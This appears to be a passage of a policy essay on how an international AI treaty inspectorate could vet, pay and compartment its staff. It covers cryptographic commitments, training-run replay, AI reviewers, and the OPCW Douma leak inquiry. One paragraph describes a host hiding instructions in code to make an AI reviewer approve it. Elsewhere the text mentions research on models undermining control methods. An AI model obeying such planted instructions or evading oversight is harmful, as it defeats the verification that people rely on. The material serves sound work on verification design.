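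An inspectorate could afford to pay its assessors much more. Fifty assessors at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, which is about the price of 1,600 H100 chips in 2025 and small compared with the cost of a large data centre. The political obstacles would be greater than the financial ones, because governments that fund international organisations may object to paying an assessor several times as much as the Director-General. Higher pay would also fail if a government took the money, as the Soviet Union did with its citizens' UN salaries.

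Most inspectors wouldn't need such high salaries. A technician who checks serial numbers against a registry has skills that employers pay less for, and would see fewer secrets. The inspectorate could reserve the highest pay for the few people who read training code, though the pay gap would also show intelligence services which employees were worth approaching.

### Generalists, rosters and waiting periods

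Choosing inspectors for their neutrality would reduce competence very little for much of the work. Jon Wolfsthal, an arms control expert, told The Christian Science Monitor in 2002 that an inspector did not need to be an expert in biological weapons to be useful, and that a trained and competent one could be "American or Armenian". Inspectors also don't need to be AI experts or come from a particular country to count chips, check seals and read power meters. UNMOVIC gave its inspectors at least five weeks of training, and an AI inspectorate could probably teach an electrical engineer from any country to do these jobs in a few months.

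A generalist reading training code could follow a checklist, but the host's engineers could explain away almost anything the checklist did not cover. The inspectorate would therefore need a core of experts. If that core were very small, nobody else on the staff could tell whether one of them had made an honest mistake or had lied. The inspectorate would also need interpreters who knew the technical vocabulary in both English and Chinese. UNMOVIC never had enough interpreters who understood technical Iraqi jargon. An interpreter hears every word of an interview, so hiring one in a hurry from a government's list would be a serious risk.

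A roster of outside experts, like the one UNMOVIC used, would keep assessors' skills up to date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, so an expert who spent seven years away from the work would fall far behind. But people on the roster would return to their regular jobs between inspections, so an assessor could read one company's training code in March and work for its competitor in April. That makes a roster a bad way to find people who read code, though it is a reasonable way to find experts on cooling systems or networking hardware.

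A cooling-off period could reduce this problem by making former assessors wait before they join an AI developer. At the current pace of AI progress, a year's wait would make a remembered training method considerably less useful, but the wait would have to be longer under a treaty that slowed progress. The inspectorate should pay people during this time. An unpaid wait would drive away applicants and leave former assessors short of money just when an intelligence service might approach them. Even if paid, a former assessor could still describe the method in private conversation, because the wait only prevents them from taking a job.

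A waiting period before an engineer joins the inspectorate is harder to justify. It would loosen ties to a former employer, but a two-year wait could leave the engineer's knowledge one to four cycles out of date. Letting new assessors start at once, but keeping them away from their former employer's sites for a few years, would probably be better. They could still be tempted to find fault with its competitors, so this rule would work best when the former employer has only a small stake in what they find.

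### Evaluators already inside AI companies

A few people outside the AI companies have recently gained the kind of experience an assessor would need. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team's six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no equity in the company.

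OpenAI followed in November with a pilot for four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols that include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to keep them aligned or under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's own alignment tests.

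The pilot gives outsiders less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have very narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

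These restrictions may protect secrets, but they would be hard to accept in a treaty inspection. A company that chooses its evaluators, approves their contacts and can end the arrangement has far more control than a host state should have over inspectors. The evaluators at least have the right to tell the public about some of the limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. An AI treaty could give inspectors the same right, so that a host could not redact the evidence for a finding without the public knowing.

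Anthropic said those redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The METR team therefore knows things that a rival government would want to know. Its members would make excellent assessors, but they are also obvious targets for recruitment by intelligence services, whether or not they ever join an inspectorate. If one of them joined and inspected a data centre in Shanghai, Anthropic might worry about what that person would reveal, perhaps by accident.

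The group with this kind of access is also small, perhaps only a few dozen people, since the two teams whose size is public have six each. An inspectorate that hired ten of them could seriously weaken outside scrutiny of the companies.

China would be unlikely to trust the neutrality of evaluators who learned this work inside American companies, at those companies' invitation. Even some American critics doubt their independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but the disclosure would hardly reassure a Chinese official. American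 companies would presumably react the same way to evaluators who had learned the work at Chinese developers.

The evaluators might be more acceptable as teachers. They could help write inspection procedures and train assessors from other countries, who would learn how to examine a training run without first working for a company. China could also lend teachers, and the trainees could practise on models whose code is already public. Training many experts this way would take years, however, and an agreement signed soon would need some almost at once. In the meantime, Washington and Beijing might openly accept each other's experts, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at Votkinsk and in Utah, and use neutral staff for the rest of the work.

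### What the UN's AI panel does about nationality and interests

The UN has already had to choose a politically acceptable group of AI experts. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with no more than two of any one nationality, according to the United Nations. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General proposed the 40, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. The United States and Germany were among the countries with two members, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

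The panel reviews research and has no inspection powers, so it can manage with few people who have recently trained a frontier model. Its limit of two members per country out of 40, or 5%, would weaken an inspectorate much more. A staff of 100 could include only five Americans and five Chinese, although the two countries produced more than four-fifths of the papers at the conference that The Star described.

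A limit on how many staff can come from one country would stop a government from filling an inspectorate with its own citizens, but not from using third-country agents or false passports. An inspectorate that used such a limit should apply it to each kind of job. Otherwise one country could stay within its overall share while holding most of the posts that involve reading code or choosing which sites to visit. The limit for assessors would have to be looser than the panel's, at least until the inspectorate had trained more people from other countries.

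Members of the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Serving in a personal capacity is a weak safeguard on its own, since members of UNMOVIC's advisory college did so too and some still expressed national views. The disclosure rule also depends on who enforces it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that governments could not agree on detailed procedures and left them to the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. In the UN's climate panel, a plenary of all member states sets such rules. An inspectorate's conflict-of-interest rules should be in the treaty or an annex, because its leaders will have conflicts of their own.

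Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the panel's first report contained no declarations of its members' interests. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a committee review them in confidence. They recommend that the AI panel publish its members' declarations. The European Union's AI Act takes the same approach to its own scientific panel, and the Future of Life Institute, in its *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts*, asked that those declarations go online within two weeks and cover close relatives.

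Publishing personal disclosures makes sense for scientists who write public reports, but it could be dangerous for inspectors. A searchable list of their investments, debts and relatives would save an intelligence service months of work. The climate panel's confidential review is a better model for an inspectorate, provided that the review committee can bar an inspector from particular sites and that no single government controls the committee. Host states would still want some assurance about an inspector's past, and they could ask the committee about a former employer without seeing the whole file.

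## How can an inspection be arranged so that one disloyal inspector learns little?

Vetting will miss some spies, and an inspectorate that needs rare experts can't reject everyone with questionable ties. It should therefore assume that somebody on its staff is disloyal and limit what that person can learn or change. The usual method is compartmentation, dividing information so that each person sees only what their task requires. Engineers also hope to build machines that examine an AI company's secrets and give the inspectors only the result.

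### Blix's rules for intelligence

Soon after Hans Blix took over UNMOVIC in 2000, he explained in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* how it would handle tips from intelligence agencies. His impression was that UNSCOM had received intelligence through many channels and that different groups had handled it. At UNMOVIC, a single specialist would receive everything and assess it critically, because Blix thought there was almost as much disinformation around as valid information. Blix could also see the material.

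The government that supplied a tip would decide whether anyone else could see it. That government would also decide whether inspectors could act on the tip, since a visit to the right building might reveal the source. It would get nothing in return. Blix said UNMOVIC was "not in the intelligence-trading business". He had followed the same practice at the IAEA, where he said it had worked.

These rules address some of what went wrong at UNSCOM, where governments that helped could ask for inspection reports and Washington came to control the radio recordings. Under Blix's rules, a government could not expect information in return for its help. A spy on an inspection team would know where the team was going but not who had suggested the site. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the inspectorate would pass its inspection results to the United States and China, although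 it would also have to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets".

Intelligence agencies would still learn what the inspectors suspect from the requests they receive. Blix acknowledged that UNMOVIC might have to tell agencies what it was interested in. The specialist would also be a very attractive target, because a spy in that job could read every tip, suppress the good ones and warn the host. A second specialist from a rival country might catch this, but governments would then share less. The United States, for example, would be very unlikely to give a tip about a hidden Chinese data centre to an office with a Chinese official in it.

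### Fewer people, later notice and access logs

An AI inspectorate could also separate the staff who visit data centres from the analysts who study records. A field inspector would count racks without knowing whether a tip, an odd power reading or a routine schedule had prompted the visit. An analyst would compare power records from many sites, each identified by a number instead of a name, though anyone who follows the industry could probably still recognise the largest data centres by their power use.

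As few people as possible should know which site will be inspected next, because an early warning can ruin an inspection. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee independently has a 5% chance of being disloyal. If 20 people know next week's site, the chance that at least one of them is disloyal is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If three people know, it is 14%. Everyone else can learn the destination on the day of travel, though this makes it harder to arrange visas, interpreters and equipment. The host will still receive whatever notice the treaty requires.

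Inspectors can leave some choices until they are inside the building. If they draw lots in the server hall to decide which racks to open, nobody can leak the selection beforehand. Both sides have to trust the draw, which they can do if it uses a cryptographic coin flip. The inspectors and the host each pick a secret number, lock it in before either reveals theirs, and then combine the two. The result is random as long as at least one side picked at random.

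Access logs record who opened which file and when. After a leak, they could narrow the suspects to the people who had opened the leaked report. They could also expose someone who keeps opening files about sites assigned to other inspectors. But a careful spy could avoid notice by opening only the files the job requires, and logs don't capture what people overhear in conversation. The inspectorate would also have to keep a copy of the logs where its own system administrators can't edit them.

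Moving staff between jobs gradually undoes these divisions. An employee who has spent two years in the field, two as an analyst and two choosing sites knows all three parts of the work. That experience helps produce good managers, but it would also make the employee unusually valuable to an intelligence service.

### Escorts and managed access

Hosts can protect themselves through managed access, a set of rules that let inspectors answer their question while the host covers or withholds unrelated secrets. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may clear papers from offices, cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether certain listed chemicals are present. It may ask the inspectors to pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort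 to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors continuously. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that states have accepted considerable exposure to inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and inspections under their treaties mostly involved simple measurements. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones, which gave governments time to get used to inspectors, but an AI agreement signed in a hurry would not give them that time.

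At a data centre, escorts could cover screens and whiteboards, since an inspector who has come to count chips needs to see little besides labels and serial numbers. But escorts are also a risk to the inspectorate, because some may work for the host's intelligence service. Over several days together, an escort might notice which inspector drinks, complains about pay or dislikes the team leader. Changing the escorts often would give each one less time to get to know an inspector and recruit them.

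Managed access works badly for training code, because the parts a company wants to keep secret are often the parts inspectors need to check. A chemical company can cover a machine and still let inspectors test a sample for banned chemicals. But if an AI company blacks out the unusual part of its training code, inspectors can't tell whether that part breaks the rules.

Inspectors could check compliance with some AI rules without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would mainly look at cables and network equipment. They could also confirm that a company had switched off a cluster. A spy would learn almost nothing secret from either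 check, but these rules restrict harmless training as much as dangerous training.

### Pairs of inspectors from rival states

An inspectorate can send its staff in pairs and forbid either member to work alone. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft, suggests that a host might insist on teams with diverse backgrounds whose members keep watch on each other. If we again assume an invented 5% chance that each inspector is disloyal, a team of six has about a 26% chance of including at least one disloyal inspector (1 − 0.95⁶), but the chance that both members of a given pair are disloyal is only 0.25% (0.05²). A lone spy will struggle to falsify a finding if every finding needs two independent accounts.

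The calculation assumes that the two inspectors' loyalties are unrelated, which may be wrong. One intelligence service could recruit both, a spy could recommend a friend for the job, or the host could bribe the whole team during a long visit. If any of this happened in one pair in 100, disloyal pairs would be at least four times as common as calculated.

Pairing inspectors from rival states makes it less likely that both work for the same service. If an American and a Chinese inspector were both spies, they would probably be working against each other. They might still cooperate if the host paid them both, or if they were inspecting a third country whose secrets both governments wanted.

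Inspectors from rival states will also disagree in good faith. If a finding needs both inspectors' signatures, either government can block it through its own inspector. It would be safer for each inspector to write a separate account, without seeing the other's, and for headquarters to investigate the differences.

Sending inspectors in pairs increases the risk of a leak, because a second inspector can't stop the first from remembering what they saw and may also be a spy. If each inspector has a 5% chance of being a spy, the chance that a pair includes at least one is nearly 10% (1 − 0.95²). Pairs therefore suit jobs where the main danger is a false report, such as counting chips and checking seals. Where the main danger is that someone will memorise a training method, it would be best if no human read the code.

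### Machines that examine secrets for the inspectors

Nuclear researchers faced a similar problem with warheads, because the measurements that confirm a warhead is real can also reveal its design. They developed information barriers, devices that examine secret data and release only an agreed type of answer. Cankaya describes two. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that inspectors could examine fully, and it turned readings from a radiation detector into a "go" or "no-go" result. TRIS used custom hardware to perform one specific operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. An AI inspectorate would need a barrier that could handle far more complicated evidence.

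Several AI proposals start by preventing the host from changing the evidence later. A computer can turn any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the file, but reconstructing a large file from its hash is practically impossible. A company can therefore make a cryptographic commitment by giving inspectors a hash of each record now and keeping the record itself private. If the inspectors later ask for the record, the company can't substitute a harmless one.

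Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a network tap that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and send inspectors hashes of the traffic. A glass splitter would give the host a copy of everything the tap sends them, so the host could confirm that it contained only hashes. Inspectors would then ask for random records. Checking 3,200 records would have about a 96% chance of catching a company that had misreported one in 1,000. The tap would not directly detect a forbidden job inside the data centre, but should make it hard to get the results out unnoticed.

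Power meters could help to detect a forbidden job. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the electricity that the chips use with what the declared work should need, since unexplained consumption could indicate hidden work. They expect significant margins of error, so a small forbidden job might go unnoticed.

Computers then have to examine the records. Baker and colleagues propose doing this in a sealed room inside another room. The inspectorate would supply and guard the computers inside, so the host couldn't rig them. The host would control the outer room, where it could block radio signals and check that nobody left with a storage device. Someone could still bribe a guard, but companies already face this risk in their own data centres.

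Cankaya would put at least three computer systems in such a room: the host's, the inspectors' and a third party's. Each would do the same check, and no result would leave the room unless all the systems' results matched. Powerful AI chips that neither side fully trusts could do the heavy calculations. These chips would not receive the company's claimed answer, so they couldn't copy it.

One useful check is to repeat small parts of a training run. *SciCheck* (2026) describes this for scientists who want to confirm each other's results. The scientist divides the run into short segments, saves a copy of the model at the start of each, and commits to these records with a hash. After that, a random draw decides which segments the verifier will repeat. The verifier measures how far the result of each repeated segment is from the claimed result.

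*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested a related method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On a model at the top of that range, the method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. But Amazon's Ergo is more than 500 times as large as that model. The practical version of the method also assumes that the trainer can't break into a disguised program on the trainer's own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for academics, but a government with a large intelligence service might be able to break in.

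Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need for a sealed room. They let a company prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs. In one test that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) through a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on one chip. Training a large model takes an enormous number of such passes plus further calculations, so this method is still far too slow to check whole training runs.

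### AI reviewers

Repeating a segment can show that a company ran the code it declared, but not whether the treaty allowed that code. Deciding that takes judgement, which an AI reviewer might supply without a human reading the code. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype in which an AI model runs inside protected hardware, reads private files and answers questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron tested it on the code behind 21 computer science papers, with questions such as whether the code implemented the system in the paper, and it could tell the right code from the wrong code.

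Rowstron limits how much the answers can reveal. Each answer has four possible values, or two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits. That is about ten characters of text, which is far too little for a model's weights but might be enough for an idea. A spy with a list of 1,000 methods that a company might be using would need only about ten yes-or-no questions to find the right one (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

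The host should see the questions in advance and be able to refuse those that go beyond the treaty. But if it knows exactly what the inspectors will ask, it can prepare code that passes. To prevent this, the two sides could agree on a long list of permitted questions and draw some at random for each inspection.

Baker and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer's memory can be wiped, unlike a human's. But a company could hide instructions in its code that tell the reviewer to approve the code. Rowstron's system does not prevent this. It keeps a record of everything the reviewer read, so the company can't later deny what it showed, but the record normally stays private. The prototype also sends some material to an outside company's AI model for the harder reasoning. China would be unlikely to send its developers' code to an American company, and the United States would presumably refuse the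 reverse.

### What exists today

| Measure | What inspectors receive | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Escorted visits, chip counts and seals | A view of the hardware | Usable now, but needs many staff |
| Information barriers for warheads | "Go" or "no-go" | Researchers have built them for radiation measurements |
| Network taps that send only hashes | Hashes | Ordinary taps are common; the version for rival states is a design |
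| Repeating parts of a training run | Match or mismatch | Tested on fairly small models |
| A sealed room that rival states both trust | An agreed result | A proposal |
| AI reviewer | One of four answers | A prototype, tested on research code |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proof of a result | Demonstrated on medium-sized models, but too slow for large training runs |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as deployable now but labour-intensive. It cites earlier work which concluded that the most demanding kind of AI audit, meant to detect active deception, was not yet feasible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include monitoring devices outside the chips, and three include repeating declared work.

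Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make rules on data centres verifiable, using a data centre that both sides have checked. Scher and Thiergart call such shared computing infrastructure "a tall order" but note that more physical access can often replace missing technology. An inspectorate founded soon would therefore need the most physical access in its first years, which would expose it most to a disloyal assessor when it had the least experience of vetting assessors.

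### Who builds the machine?

If a machine rather than an inspector reads the code, an intelligence service has a reason to tamper with the machine. A host that remembers the antennas reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's camera relays will worry that the machine transmits more than it should, and the inspectors will worry that the host has rigged it to approve everything.

It's very hard to show that a complex chip hasn't been sabotaged. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip design by changing the distribution of chemical impurities during manufacture. This added no parts and left the layout unchanged, so even inspection with an electron microscope would probably not reveal it. Nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. One review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method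 for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Joint construction would help somewhat. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published designs, perhaps develop them together, and watch each other's manufacturing. This works only if each side has engineers who could recognise a trick. The inspectorate would have to vet its own engineers, since one of them could introduce a weakness that looked like an ordinary mistake.

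Random selection makes tampering riskier. Suppose the inspectorate delivers 20 identical network taps. The host picks ten at random and takes them apart, and technicians install the other ten. If one of the 20 contains a hidden transmitter, the host has a 50% chance of picking it. If five do, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 98%. The host still has to recognise the transmitter, and a chip with altered impurities might go unnoticed.

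Cankaya argues that imperfect checks can be enough against a state that wants to cheat secretly, because the state has to avoid detection every time. That depends on the consequences of being caught, since an intelligence service may accept a 50% risk of detection if the worst outcome is minor public embarrassment.

Another approach is for each side to build its own device and compare the results. Each government then has to trust only its own electronics, plus simple parts such as glass splitters that both can examine under a microscope. But a device could still be rigged to leak information through deliberate errors, and a single error could be enough to confirm that the other side uses a particular method. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on how many errors they will tolerate before they investigate.

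Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, could make parts of the system more trustworthy. Engineers could prove, for instance, that a filter can release only one of four permitted answers. This is most practical for small programs, and Cankaya points to a prototype output filter with only 3,543 lines of hardware code. The proof would not cover a tampered chip or a mistake in the specification. It would show that an AI reviewer could send out only permitted answers, but not that the reviewer had judged the code correctly.

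### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and requires new models to reason in text that people can read. A company declares a run on 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days. At 40% of the chips' top speed, the run would use about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within the cap. Suppose also that the sealed room and the other devices exist and work. The inspectorate has to find out whether the chips did only this run and whether the code follows the rule on reasoning.

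Before the run, an American and a Chinese inspector learn their destination on the morning they travel to the site. With escorts beside them, they count the chips, check the seals on the taps and power meters, and confirm that no cable bypasses a tap. Each writes a separate account. Meanwhile, an assessor at headquarters draws questions for the AI reviewer from the agreed list. One is whether the code rewards the model for reasoning in a form that people can't read.

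During the run, the company divides the training into 10,000 segments, or about 333 a day, and saves a copy of the model at the start of each segment. Every evening it sends the inspectorate a hash of the day's records. The two sides then draw two of that day's segments by coin flip. The company keeps the records of those two segments and may delete the rest. By the end of the run, they have drawn 60 segments.

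In the sealed room, the computers repeat the 60 segments, which make up 0.6% of the run. This would take 60 similar chips about three days. If the company broke the rules in 5% of the segments, the chance that the draw included at least one of those segments is about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If it broke them in only one segment, the chance is 0.6%. In the same room, the AI reviewer reads the code and answers the assessor's questions.

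At headquarters, an analyst receives the chip count, the total power use, the number of segments that matched and the reviewer's answers. If the power use is too low to have supported a second large job and the other information is consistent with compliance, the analyst writes that the run appears to comply. The head of the inspectorate compares this with any relevant tips and sends the finding to the member states.

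| Role | What they see | What they never see |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence specialist | Tips and who supplied them | Training code, data and weights |
| Planner who chooses sites | Declarations and requests to visit particular sites | The sources of tips, and training code |
| Field inspectors | Racks, cables, seals and serial numbers | Tips, training code and the results from the sealed room |
| Host's escorts | The inspectors and everything they touch | Tips and plans for other inspections |
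| Operators in the sealed room | Whether the computers are working | The code, data and weights on them |
| Assessor | The questions and the reviewer's answers | The code itself |
| Analyst | Chip count, power total, matches and answers | Tips, training code, data and weights |
| Head of the inspectorate | The finding and any relevant tips | Training code, data and weights |
| Other governments | The finding | The evidence behind it |

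A spy among the field inspectors would learn the layout of the building, and a spy working as the assessor would learn a few answers. A spy working as the planner could still warn the host about the visit, but not about which segments the inspectors will check, because those are drawn after the company has committed to its records.

If a segment doesn't match, the company may have cheated, but a computer may also have failed, or the repeated calculation may have come out slightly differently. One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition is much harder for training than for using a finished model. *SciCheck* measures how close the results are instead, but a wider margin also lets more cheating go undetected. If the system wrongly reported a mismatch for one honest segment in 1,000, about 6% of honest 60-segment runs would trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999⁶⁰). The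 same reader warned that a cheat could hide among such alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them.

Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on steps that reveal more as an investigation continues. They could first repeat the segment on different machines and then ask the company for an explanation. As a last resort, an assessor might have to read the disputed part of the code in a room the host controls. The inspectorate would then rely on the assessor's loyalty again, although the assessor would see much less than the whole program. A disloyal operator might cause a mismatch to get a colleague into that room.

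### What divided knowledge costs

Dividing information among inspectors can cause them to miss connections. Suppose a field inspector at a data centre notices new cooling pipes running to the building next door, an analyst sees that the site has ordered more network equipment than it needs, and the intelligence specialist has a vague tip about a second cluster. Each clue has an innocent explanation, but together they would justify a search. In a strictly divided inspectorate, perhaps only the head could connect them, and the head might be busy with 50 other sites.

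Inspectors who see only part of the evidence also find it harder to challenge a wrong conclusion. A manager can tell a doubtful inspector that he or she hasn't seen the rest of the evidence, roughly as the OPCW told two former inspectors who disputed its report on the Douma attack. The manager may be right, but the inspector can't check without seeing that evidence. Compartmentation can therefore help a spy falsify a finding, if the spy is senior enough to combine the pieces of evidence.

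Information barriers take this further, because no inspector sees the underlying evidence. If the machine reports a violation and the company denies it, nobody at the inspectorate knows first-hand who is right. Commitments help because they let inspectors later run a different test on records they know are unchanged. Cankaya wants newer software to re-examine old records for this reason. But this only works for records the company has kept, which in the example would be the 60 segments and not the other 9,940.

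An inspectorate could give a small review group a full view of a case before it publishes a serious finding. It could choose three people by lot from different countries and require them to answer any written objection from the staff. If each had the same invented 5% chance of being disloyal, there would be a 14% chance that at least one was. Even this group should therefore not see training code or the names of informants unless the dispute depends on them.

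Access should be most restricted for training code, the sources of tips and the choice of the next site, because leaks about these would do the most harm. The inspectorate can share chip counts and power totals more freely among its own staff. A spy would gain relatively little from them, and colleagues who can discuss them openly are more likely to notice inconsistencies.

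## What should happen when an inspector is accused of spying or leaking?

Dividing information among inspectors limits what any one of them can reveal, but some secrets will still get out, and host states will sometimes accuse inspectors of spying. The inspectorate then has to protect its information, treat the accused person fairly and keep inspecting, usually before it knows what happened. The published proposals for AI verification seem to contain no procedure for handling such cases. The most useful precedents are a leak from the OPCW and a long dispute between Iran and the IAEA.

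### Spies, leakers, whistleblowers and the falsely accused

| | What the person did | Evidence that would support this | Evidence that could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy | Secretly worked for a government | Hidden contact with an intelligence officer, unexplained money, or copying files on many unrelated cases | Ordinary friendships with officials from home |
| Leaker | Gave confidential material to outsiders without permission | Access logs, traces on a storage device, or a marked copy that turns up outside | A hacker used the person's account |
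| Whistleblower | Disclosed information to expose wrongdoing | Earlier written complaints, and a disclosure limited to the wrongdoing | A spy complained first as cover |
| Falsely accused | None of these | Logs showing that the person never had the leaked file, or proof that it came from elsewhere | The person refused an interview on a lawyer's advice |

An inspector who gives a newspaper a report that managers have suppressed is both a leaker and a whistleblower. An intelligence service might befriend a genuine whistleblower and offer to help. Investigators can often establish what someone disclosed, but the person's motive is much harder to establish.

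Investigators may not be able to tell whether an insider was involved in a leak. In April 2018, a day after Dutch intelligence caught four Russian officers outside the OPCW, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report on the Salisbury poisoning. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), he suggested that a chemical called BZ had poisoned the victims. The OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had used to check the laboratory's work. A hacker, an insider or a government with lawful access could have given Moscow the report.

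### The leak from the Douma investigation

More than 40 people died in the rebel-held Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France blamed a chemical attack by the Syrian government and bombed government sites. On 1 March 2019, an OPCW fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon.

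That May, a group of academics who doubted the official account published an internal OPCW document on their website. Its author, the OPCW engineer Ian Henderson, had studied two gas cylinders found at the scene. He thought someone had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from an aircraft, which implied that the rebels had staged the attack.

The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry in July 2019. His deputy led it with help from two outside investigators, according to the deputy's remarks to member states (OPCW, 2020). The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes interviews with 29 current staff, former staff and outsiders, and searches of emails and other electronic records. It accuses two former inspectors, whom it calls A and B. Inspector A was Henderson, and Inspector B was Brendan Whelan, a chemist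 who had written most of an early draft of the mission's findings.

Neither man took part in the inquiry on the OPCW's terms. The OPCW invited both men to The Hague at its own expense to review the draft report. Henderson did not reply, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW considered incompatible with its procedures. According to Al-Bab, Whelan had also responded to an interview request with questions about the inquiry's procedure and scope.

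The investigators found that Henderson had asked university professors to help with his study even though his team leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public information. A forensic check found files on it that the OPCW had classified as "Highly Protected", its most sensitive category. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need to see it. Whelan left the OPCW in August 2018 but kept discussing Highly Protected information with its staff, some of whom had no need to know it.

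The inquiry called these breaches deliberate and serious, but it did not have enough evidence to find that either man had sent the document to the website. It also made no finding that either worked for a foreign government. Al-Bab points out that a Russian letter to the OPCW made remarkably similar arguments about the cylinders more than two weeks before the document appeared online. Even if Russia had seen the document, this would not show who supplied it.

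In response to the inquiry, the OPCW made confidentiality training compulsory for all staff and required them to confirm every year that they understood their duties. It also began comparing its rules with those of six other international organisations and reviewing its code of conduct. The inquiry's report contained no proposals to make it easier for staff to dispute a finding.

### Did the OPCW suppress dissent?

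The two inspectors' supporters say managers closed every proper route before anything leaked. Maté's *New Leaks Shatter OPCW's Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* draws on leaked documents and Henderson's testimony to members of the UN Security Council. Maté writes for The Grayzone, a website that has campaigned for the inspectors.

Henderson said that a senior official had seen no reason his study and the official one could not both go ahead. When he finished, colleagues reviewed his summary, but the mission's leader refused to accept it. Henderson put a copy in the OPCW's document archive, and the same senior official ordered staff to "remove all traces" of it. Henderson also sought a meeting with Arias and sent a dossier to the internal oversight office, without success. He claimed that about 20 inspectors shared his concerns.

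Whelan objected that the final report did not mention advice from German military toxicologists. The mission had consulted them in June 2018, and according to leaked minutes they saw no link between the victims' symptoms and chlorine. Whelan (2026) writes that he complained to Arias in March 2019 and got no answer until June, when Arias reminded him of his secrecy agreement. In August, Whelan asked two former colleagues to help him raise the matter. An official told them that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person", according to an email the OPCW later gave to a tribunal.

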